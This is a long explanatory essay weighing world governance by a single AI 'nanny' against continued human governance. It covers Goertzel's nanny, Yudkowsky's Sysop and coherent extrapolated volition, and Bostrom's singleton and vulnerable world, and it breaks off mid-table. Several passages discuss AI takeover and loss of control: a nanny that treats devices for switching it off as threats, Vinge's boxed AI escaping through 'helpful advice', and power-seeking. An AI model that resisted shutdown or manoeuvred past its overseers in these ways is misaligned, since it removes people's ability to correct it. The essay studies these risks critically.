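# Government of the world by a single AI "nanny" or continued government by humans: the arguments for each

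## What is an AI nanny, and what would human governance mean instead?

An AI nanny is an artificial intelligence with worldwide power to prevent dangerous technology, especially rival AIs, for a limited period. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that could use surveillance and robots across the planet. It would hold back the most dangerous inventions while humanity worked out how to proceed safely. Under human governance, people and their institutions keep final authority. They may rely heavily on AI, even for most of the daily work of government, as long as they can overrule and replace the systems they use.

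For years, mainly futurists discussed whether an AI should govern the world. By late 2026 it had become an open dispute, and some people were arguing for a handover, a deliberate transfer of final authority over humanity's future to AI.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and Goertzel used it as a book title. Researchers still disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties, from perception to social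 cognition, to profile its strengths and weaknesses.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra only did faster what he could already do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark.

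Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. It differs from AGI in level of ability, which is separate from breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, for example, while the first large language models could do many things but not very well. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the gap between a mouse and a human to measure how far above people a superintelligence would be. Goertzel wanted his nanny to be about as far above people as people are above apes, which is why he called it only mildly superhuman.

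The singularity is a period in which AI improving AI drives technological change too fast and deep for people to foresee its outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years and described their arrival as a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who described this mechanism in the 1960s. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

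Chalmers breaks this argument into three steps. People will build human-level AI, that will lead to AI above the human level, and the process will continue until AI is as far above us as we are above mice. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The last step is the most open to doubt. Chalmers stipulates that each generation improves on the one before by at least some fixed amount, since ever smaller gains could level off well short of superintelligence, but a sceptic can reasonably doubt that the gains will stay that large. Of the 26 commentaries he was replying to, he counted about four that treated a singularity as likely, about eleven that leaned that way or were sympathetic to the idea, and about seven that rejected it outright.

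He also lists "defeaters", things that would stop the process even if the reasoning is sound: a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build the next generation. An AI nanny would be a defeater that people built on purpose, and Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents it that way.

Good forecast that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, set the harder target of Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it changes itself. Vinge distrusted such hopes, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would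 no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Some of this can now be measured. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original tasks, and that some capabilities have kept growing exponentially on an updated set that includes far longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. On the day that report came out, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous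 open problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians had run those checks by the next day.

AI has improved more slowly at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported. Much of governing also calls for judgment, because no one can write a machine-checkable proof that a tax or a ban was wise.

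METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the first turn of Good's loop. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside one leading company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its main finding, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A doubling is also far from an explosion. Still, evaluators are now trying to measure the feedback of AI into AI research, which Chalmers could treat as a matter for later decades or centuries.

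### Bostrom's singleton

The term "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), covers both rule by a machine and rule by people. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

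The first power is the hard one to achieve. Bostrom counts the United Nations among the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, but it is nowhere near being a singleton. It cannot stop a great power from defying it. Even a true government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would have rivals it did not control.

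In other respects the concept is much wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. It doesn't need a capital, a ruler or a founding act. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can detect and punish cheats, everyone else has good reason to join, and the code spreads across the world. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to make world society act as though it had common goals. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures happen to arrive at the same values.

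A singleton also does not have to run people's lives. It might contain many independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants might choose its policies by vote. A machine singleton could be almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest alone. But a singleton would not necessarily be benevolent. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, adds that one might destroy the civilization it had just taken over.

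According to Bostrom, these very different orders can all solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, the standard example, each side would prefer that nobody armed, but each arms anyway because it cannot count on the others to stop. An agency that can bind all of them removes the reason to race, so a singleton, whether human or machine, appeals to people who worry about a race to build superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a single agency at the top but does not specify whether people or machines make up that agency, which is what supporters of an AI nanny and supporters of human governance disagree about.

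### Four arrangements

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four arrangements, partly because all of them could involve the same cameras, robots and software. The arrangements differ in who makes the final decisions and who can change the rules.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary AI nanny | The AI, until its term ends | In Goertzel's version, nobody during the term |
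| A permanent governing AI | The AI, with no end date | The AI alone, or nobody |
| A human authority with AI as its instrument | The people who run that authority | Those people, or whoever can replace them |
| Many AIs and no single authority | Nobody worldwide | Nobody alone; rules shift through bargaining, competition or force |

People could argue with Goertzel's AI nanny but could not overrule it. He would give it a strong inhibition against changing its own goals. He would also have it avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its instructions. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the possibility, which he raised himself, that someone might discover a fatal flaw shortly after the machine takes charge, when nobody can undo the mistake.

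Goertzel's AI nanny would have a mandate to cede control of the world within 200 years to a more intelligent AI. People would use the interval to learn what sort of successor they wanted, but the design does not return power to them. The human nanny in his comparison "watches over children while they grow up, and then goes away", leaving them to run their own lives. An AI nanny could also be designed to return power to people, which would fit the name better.

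Goertzel's later paper also considers a machine that would forestall the singularity "eternally", and LessWrong's wiki lists three versions of the idea: delay until a set date, delay until certain conditions hold, and permanent delay. The word "nanny" fits only a guardian that eventually leaves, so a machine that stays is better described as a permanent governing AI. The conditional version is harder to classify. Its rule is temporary if people judge whether the conditions hold and can enforce their judgment, but if the machine is the judge, its rule ends only when it decides that they hold. Renewals also make the distinction between temporary and permanent rule less clear. Goertzel suggested that if the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years, humanity might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries.

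A permanent governing AI could let people vote on nearly everything and step in only to block, say, the building of a rival, so it need not be a tyrant. This is still AI government unless the voters could also remove the AI by a vote that would take effect. If they could, they have the last word, and the arrangement is human governance with a very powerful civil servant.

Human governance need not be democratic or kind, so anyone who defends it has to say which humans would govern. Goertzel answers the objection that the nanny's builders might secretly install an override that made it obey only them. An AI would then appear to rule the world, but a handful of humans would actually rule it. Because those humans would have the last word, this would be human governance with AI as an instrument, the same category as an elected world federation that uses AI to inspect laboratories.

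They also have to show that the humans who have the last word actually make the decisions. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge argued that the prisoner, over some years of his own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Officials who depend on advice they cannot understand are in a similar position to the jailers, and may decide very little even if they sign every order.

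The fourth arrangement is the closest to the world of 2026, in which several companies and states run powerful AIs and none can dictate to the rest. It counts as human governance to the extent that each of those AIs answers to people who can overrule it. If the AIs began to act for themselves, people would no longer govern the world, even though nobody had decided to hand it over. Under Bostrom's wide definition, many separate AIs could also become a singleton without any one of them taking power, if they came to share the same values or enforced one code on each other.

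### Will it happen, and should it?

People who argue about a governing AI are often answering different questions. One is whether a single AI, or a bloc of them acting together, will govern the world. The other is whether that would be better than the alternatives, and so whether people ought to bring it about or resist it. Bostrom and Goertzel both treat these questions separately. Bostrom weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a singleton before asking whether one will form. He calls the claim that one will form the singleton hypothesis, and thinks it more likely true than not. Goertzel ends his essay by telling readers who dislike the nanny that they may well have one in their future anyway.

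Whether an outcome is likely and whether it is good are separate questions. Vinge thought that if superhuman intelligence was possible, nobody could prevent it, and he judged that the world after it might be "pretty bad". Someone else might think a wise machine would be the best ruler imaginable but see no prospect of anyone building one. The two questions also require different evidence. A forecast depends on such things as how fast the leading developer pulls away from the others and whether its lead lasts. A judgment of value depends on what makes authority legitimate, how bad a mistake would be, and how people would fare without the machine. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher whose views Goertzel summarizes, holds that AI will probably make humanity obsolete and regards this as essentially inevitable. He also urges people to adopt a philosophy on which it is desirable, but proof that it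 will happen would not support that view.

The answers do affect each other in practice. If an AI is going to govern no matter what anyone does, the useful question is which AI and on what terms. Vinge similarly argued that people might be unable to prevent the singularity but still be free to set its starting conditions. What people think desirable also helps determine what happens. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow if dangers that only a singleton could manage became more obvious, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. If the disadvantages of creating one outweighed the benefits, he thought "enlightened resistance" might make it less likely to form.

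## Which governing AIs have been proposed, and on what argument?

The main designs for a governing AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, who read and argued with each other's work in the 2000s. Both expected new technology to make catastrophes much easier to cause and thought a machine might have to prevent them. Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence with the right goals, but Goertzel reluctantly came to favor a weaker machine that would keep the world stable while people worked out what to do next.

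### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a superintelligence that would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it the Sysop, computer slang for a system operator, and defined it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". An ordinary operating system lets programs run freely but blocks them from interfering with one another, and the Sysop would treat people in much the same way. They could do anything with the matter they controlled, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

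He expected the Sysop to grow out of a "Transition Guide", the first Friendly AI to rise well above the human level. This AI would develop the necessary technology and then let everyone alive either stay on Earth or upload (run their minds on a computer) and each receive a six-billionth of the Solar System. The Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth too, so that nobody could, for example, create a conscious program on a home computer to torment it.

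Yudkowsky's argument for the Sysop starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998). Most people in the novel are software and live in independent communities called polises, at peace although no authority stands above them. Yudkowsky asked why the peace would last. If each polis grew up around its own superintelligence, he argued, founding them would be like turning over cards from a deck. Most would be harmless, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would absorb everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. If each new superintelligence had a one in a hundred chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance of founding a hundred without an aggressor would be about 37 percent, and the chance of founding five hundred without one would be less than 1 percent.

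Perfect defences would create a different problem, which he called the "hell polis". The rulers of one polis might create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could get in to help them. A Sysop underneath all the polises would prevent both outcomes.

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a deck of cards, the peaceful polises do nothing to stop the aggressor. They could also stop it by agreeing to inspect every newcomer, although a league strong enough to do that would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The argument therefore supports a single authority better than it supports a single machine.

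He regarded a Sysop as a means to an end, which a Friendly AI should adopt only if it predicted good results, and he did not want programmers to build one directly. If someone showed that neither problem was real, or that a Sysop would not solve them, his reason for wanting one would disappear. If trusting any single entity with so much power proved unsafe, a Friendly AI ought to choose many independent civilizations instead. He guessed that it would choose the Sysop, but said this depended strictly on his claim that evolution had given humans a specific tendency to abuse power, which an AI need not share.

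### Coherent extrapolated volition

Leaving so much to a Friendly AI made it important to define "friendly". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) rejected writing a list of moral principles into the machine. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI with ten commandments would override everything the list left out. For example, it might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. The programmers might also be wrong about morality. People once regarded slavery as normal, and something that seems harmless now may horrify later generations as much as slavery horrifies us.

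Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer maturing together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

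Yudkowsky named three things that make such a prediction less reliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can foresee.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got the banana and also if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. A long-distance volition is one that he would find incomprehensible.

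The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong and clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt failed visibly and safely.

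Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the purpose of extrapolated volition. He had partly been describing a pleasant world with a few background rules that everyone could understand. He now wanted extrapolated volition to be only an "initial dynamic", a procedure for asking humanity what it wanted next. The answer might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution, or nothing, in which case the system would switch itself off. This is why he started from humanity's collective wishes instead of granting each person their own. People could move from a collective system to an individual one if they preferred it, but an individual system would permanently fix the programmers' rules about how people's wishes interact and who counts as a person.

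He tested the idea by imagining that terrorists were writing the first superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. Neither he nor the terrorists could usefully tell the other to adopt their values, but each could advise the other to distrust their present opinions and consult a wiser version of everyone. He concluded that he should follow that advice himself.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone should check the result before the AI acted on it. One option was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American of 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have vetoed it out of shock at interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, and he doubted that earlier generations should have a veto over later ones.

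Yudkowsky argued that coherent extrapolated volition never hands humanity's destiny to an outside god, because the AI draws everything from human minds. He expected it to turn into direct voting as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the AI's model of what people would want could override what they actually say. Yudkowsky thought nobody should believe a politician who claimed to follow a citizen's volition while that citizen protested. He allowed an AI more room because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore begins as government by AI, because the AI has the last word, although that stage could end almost at once.

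### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, predicted that rules such as "be nice to humans", and complicated human ideals in general, would gradually be lost as an AI repeatedly modified itself. He thought simple, abstract principles were more likely to last. He proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth", under which an AI would maximize happiness, growth and choice together. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included choice because an AI that pursued only happiness and growth might painlessly replace humans with something happier and more productive.

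He saw two plausible ways forward. The "AI Buddha" would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit, at considerable risk to humanity. The "AI Big Brother", which he also gave the gentler name "Singularity Steward", would be a dictator whose main goal was stability. It would ensure peace and prosperity and prevent anyone from building overly advanced technology.

The AI Nanny developed directly from the Steward. Goertzel did not expect people to renounce useful technology, and he thought ordinary safeguards could work only under a worldwide police state, which rebels might still evade. He suspected the Steward would need an AGI for a brain. It would be smarter than people in at least some ways but would have no wish to improve itself, and it could depend on humans for its survival. He thought it would be much easier to design than the AI Buddha because its makers would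 only have to keep it stable.

Goertzel imagined the AI nanny searching surveillance data for plotters, and perhaps scanning brains worldwide for thoughts about murder or about building a self-modifying AI. It might even alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. He also thought life under it could be close to a utopia. Free from want and war, people might live in small city-states of like-minded neighbours and make spectacular progress in mathematics, music and art. The worst version of an AI nanny appears in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, whose robots place infinite value on human happiness and none on human will. Goertzel replied that an AI nanny could value free will at least as highly as happiness, and interfere only with choices that might plausibly endanger humanity's existence.

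Goertzel tentatively preferred the AI Buddha but said the final choice should depend on research. He wanted scientists to first experiment with AIs below the human level and explain their findings to the public. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, people should build the Steward and proceed very slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with other dangers they faced, they should build AGI as fast as possible. He worried that some power bloc would probably build a steward to serve its own interests.

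The Steward proposed in 2004 had no fixed term. It could allow a move beyond the human condition only when it and the vast majority of people agreed.

### The specification of the AI Nanny

By 2011 Goertzel had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards the idea of a guardian AI, which he called an AI Nanny. It would have mildly superhuman intelligence and be connected to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would control a huge force of robots and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would be programmed with an explicit list of goals and would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

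Three of the goals are strong inhibitions, which would hold the nanny back from:

- changing its own goals;
- rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

The other four are mandates, which would require it to:

- cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
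- stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals;
- keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its original goals.

Goertzel called this a simplified sketch of a class of machines, so it would be unfair to read it as strictly as a statute, but its wording still affects what kind of ruler the nanny would be. The mandate on technology covers whatever threatens the nanny's own work, so "dangerous" is defined from the nanny's point of view. That would clearly include a rival superintelligence, and it might also include a device for switching the nanny off. The mandate on disease and scarcity makes the nanny a provider as well as an enforcer, and gives it a reason to be involved in almost every part of the economy.

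Under its mandate to cede control, the nanny would hand power to another AI, not to a human government, and Goertzel does not say who would choose the successor. People would have up to two centuries of research to influence the choice, and the nanny's inhibition against unpopular actions might protect them from a successor that most of them rejected. But if a strong majority rejected every candidate, that inhibition would conflict with the mandate to hand over power, and Goertzel does not rank the two. The Steward had avoided this conflict because it could wait for people's agreement. For the nanny, Goertzel replaced that condition with a deadline of 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary.

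Goertzel also had to explain why the nanny would keep to its goals. Some critics warned that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He replied, much as Yudkowsky had, that this is a fact about human psychology and not a law of intelligence. Other critics cited Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the nanny would have no equals and would have the goal of preventing any from arising. He conceded a good deal with this answer, since a machine that works to have no equals is already seeking power, even if its makers told it to.

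*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's 2012 journal paper, used the idea to reply to Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity comes within the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that people or human-level AIs gave up the effort. Goertzel offered the nanny as one plausible way this could happen. He was now forecasting a nanny as well as proposing one, since people may come to want it as biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI grow more dangerous.

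### Goertzel's argument

Goertzel arrived at his AI nanny proposal largely by rejecting the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow and unsophisticated government agencies could enforce this. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to give up far more. Goertzel answered that if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI might come from a series of moderate breakthroughs and a lot of ordinary engineering.

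He then summed up the case for trying to build a nanny in five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor it worldwide and prevent disasters.
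4. An AI nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would, with predictably high probability, launch a full and positive singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgment. The other four are empirical claims, which Goertzel considered likely but not certain.

Goertzel argues roughly that if technology keeps advancing and making destruction easier, some small group will eventually be able to cause a catastrophe, so someone has to keep watch. If humans are losing the ability to do this, a machine must do it for them. A Friendly superintelligence could do the job, but a nanny is easier to build and could be ready sooner. The nanny should be temporary because a lasting freeze on technology would be bad. Goertzel concluded that trying to build one is "probably a good idea".

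This conclusion also requires the premise that the world would probably be better with a nanny than without one, even allowing for the chance that it goes wrong. Goertzel compared how hard two machines are to build, but the easier one could still be too dangerous to attempt. When critics said that the machine might misread its goals, he agreed that there was no perfect solution and replied that what matters is whether the project is "better than the alternatives". He did not estimate how likely the nanny was to fail, or how likely a catastrophe was without it.

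Even if humans lost the ability to monitor technology themselves, they would not necessarily need a machine to govern them. They could use AI to do the monitoring and keep the power to overrule it, so humans would still govern. To rule this out, Goertzel would have to show that people with such tools would still be too slow or too divided. His evidence in 2011 was mostly that regulators were not keeping up, but they did not yet have any AI that could help much.

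His one normative premise also leaves out how much self-government people should give up in return for safety. It concerns only the harm of holding technology back for too long, and it counts somewhat against the nanny, because two centuries is already a long restriction.

The claim that a nanny is easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence is disputed, and Goertzel attached a condition to it. He thought a slightly superhuman AGI would probably not be too difficult to turn into a nanny if its design included explicit goals, like that of OpenCog, the system he was working on. He expected more trouble with an AGI that closely imitated the human brain, because its makers would understand its inner workings less well. The leading AI systems of 2026 resemble the harder case in this respect, although they are not copies of the brain. They are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour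 through training, and their developers cannot simply read or write a list of goals inside them.

### Bostrom's four coordination problems

Goertzel is concerned mainly with small groups, and asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. Bostrom gives a different reason for a central authority, which is that competition could end badly even if nobody wanted a catastrophe. He lists four problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the highest level of power.

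One problem a singleton could prevent is an arms race, which is expensive even without a war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Another is a race to colonize space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists competing without a singleton use up the resources they share. A third is extreme inequality. A single state, group or person might be first to gain a decisive technology such as superintelligence, and then harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might itself become a singleton, but one created beforehand could divide the benefits more fairly.

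The last problem is evolution, in which competition favours whatever survives and spreads best. There is no firm reason to expect that this will always be something people value. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

These problems strengthen the case for a singleton more than the case for Goertzel's nanny, since a human world federation might solve all four. A nanny could stop an arms race during its term and prevent anyone from seizing a decisive lead. But competition in space and undesirable evolution could continue for as long as there are competitors, and would return after 200 years unless the nanny's successor also ruled alone. Anyone who takes these two problems seriously therefore has a reason to want a permanent singleton, which Goertzel did not want.

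### A necessary evil, like government

Goertzel compared the nanny with government. He wrote that people in the Stone Age didn't need government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. Later technology made government necessary and gave it the means to operate, and he thought AI and other advanced technologies were now doing the same for the nanny. He suspected that gangs of armed thugs would rule without governments, so he accepted government as "a relatively offensive thing" that people cannot do without, and he saw the nanny the same way.

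The analogy somewhat supports the idea that more dangerous technology requires stronger authority. It gives less support to putting a machine in charge, because every government so far has consisted of people, whom other people could vote out, overthrow or outlive. There have also always been several governments at once. As Bostrom points out, when one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, and some of its people can leave. If a single AI governed the world, there would be no other state to overtake it or to move to.

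Goertzel described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and bureaucracies, said that the idea of an AI nanny irritated him, and agreed with critics who called it odious. He said he would not have written the essay at 22, but at 44 he had accepted that the universe does not behave according to his ideals. He called the essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and invited readers to find something less odious that was still moderately realistic.

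### Goertzel's later views

Four years later, Goertzel (2015) repeated in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, that an "AGI Nanny" could protect humanity for a time while more advanced AGI emerged in a measured way. He wrote that it might manage the transition much better than purely human institutions. He granted that the nanny would be a kind of police state, but thought that combining policing with compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it very different from the police states of history. He admitted that the argument was not conclusive, but thought that it had "fewer and smaller gaping holes" than Bostrom's main arguments. He also suggested that something like a nanny could emerge half by accident from AI-powered monitoring tools that various groups had spread across the internet for their own reasons.

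In much of the review, however, Goertzel favoured open-source development, in which anyone can read, copy and improve the code. Bostrom had discussed a tightly controlled international project to build superintelligence, with its scientists perhaps isolated from the outside world, which Goertzel found unrealistic and elitist. He accepted that a dictator or terrorist group could copy open-source code too, but expected them to move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. He thought open development would probably lead to several AGIs that had to coordinate with one another, and guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project.

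A balance among several AGIs, in which none can dictate to the rest, is hard to combine with a nanny, which has to be able to stop all the others. The AGIs might jointly act as a nanny, and Goertzel suggested that they could fuse into some kind of shared mind, but he did not work out how that would happen or who could then restrain it.

The review also weakens his earlier claim about OpenCog. In 2011 he wrote that OpenCog's explicit goals would make it fairly easy to turn into a nanny. In 2015 he wrote that goals guide a real OpenCog system but do not rigorously drive it, and that its other processes can help redefine those goals over time. A nanny whose goals could change in this way might not keep its limits for 200 years.

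Goertzel's practical work has since taken the more decentralized approach. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a network where developers can offer AI programs and pay for each other's through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) classes it as a possible "AI-medium", in which intelligence spreads through many interacting parts and the whole has no goals of its own, and compares such media to markets and science. Such a medium has no central agent that could stop a dangerous participant, which is the nanny's main task.

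### Four levels of nanny

Turchin and colleagues also asked how intelligent a nanny would have to be. They call a safety method "local" if it makes one AI safe and "global" if it protects against every AI on Earth. Alignment is local, because a safe AI in one laboratory doesn't stop a careless laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous one. A nanny is a global solution, and they describe four levels of nanny.

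| Level | What the nanny is | Where its power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A distributed surveillance system with little intelligence | Enforcing a universal ban on self-improving AI |
| 2 | A large AI built by an international project | Extensive knowledge and models of the world, more than flexible reasoning |
| 3 | An "AI police" made up of many narrow AIs | A network that can control the appearance of self-improving AIs and other dangers |
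| 4 | Goertzel's nanny | General intelligence well above the human level |

The machine at the second level could run the surveillance system at the first. Turchin and colleagues suggest building it from many opaque neural networks, so that it would have difficulty improving itself, and making it too large to escape onto the internet. They also mention a variant called an "AI king", a human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed, whose main task would be to prevent other AIs. The king would have human values from the start, but they concede that the idea is technically, politically and morally controversial.

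They call the fourth level a form of superintelligence, while Goertzel spoke of a mildly superhuman machine, but both accounts compare the AI's lead over people to people's lead over apes. They argue that controlling a nanny at that level would raise exactly the same problems as controlling any other powerful AI. They hope for a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

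The levels rank nannies by intelligence, which also affects who can make the final decisions. A surveillance system with little intelligence cannot decide what to ban, so people would have to write the rules and could change them later. It would be a tool of human government, although a very intrusive one, and most of the world's governments would have to accept it or give way to it. Goertzel's nanny would interpret its own mandate and could outthink anyone who objected. Someone who shares his fears but rejects his remedy could therefore support the lowest level, provided governments can agree on a ban and enforce it.

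## Can human governments prevent dangerous AI without a nanny?

Goertzel designed his nanny for a world whose governments cannot stop people from building dangerous things. If governments can stop them, most of the case for the nanny disappears. Bostrom has explained in detail why governments might fail, although his remedy is stronger government. The most detailed plan for how they might succeed is a draft treaty from 2025.

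### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones have moderately harmful or mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they could not put one back if they did.

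Bostrom illustrates this with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government might have closed every physics department, but some of the banned students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It might have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. The scenario Bostrom calls optimistic includes informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot.

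Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

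The default condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

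He sorts the possible black balls by what goes wrong.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
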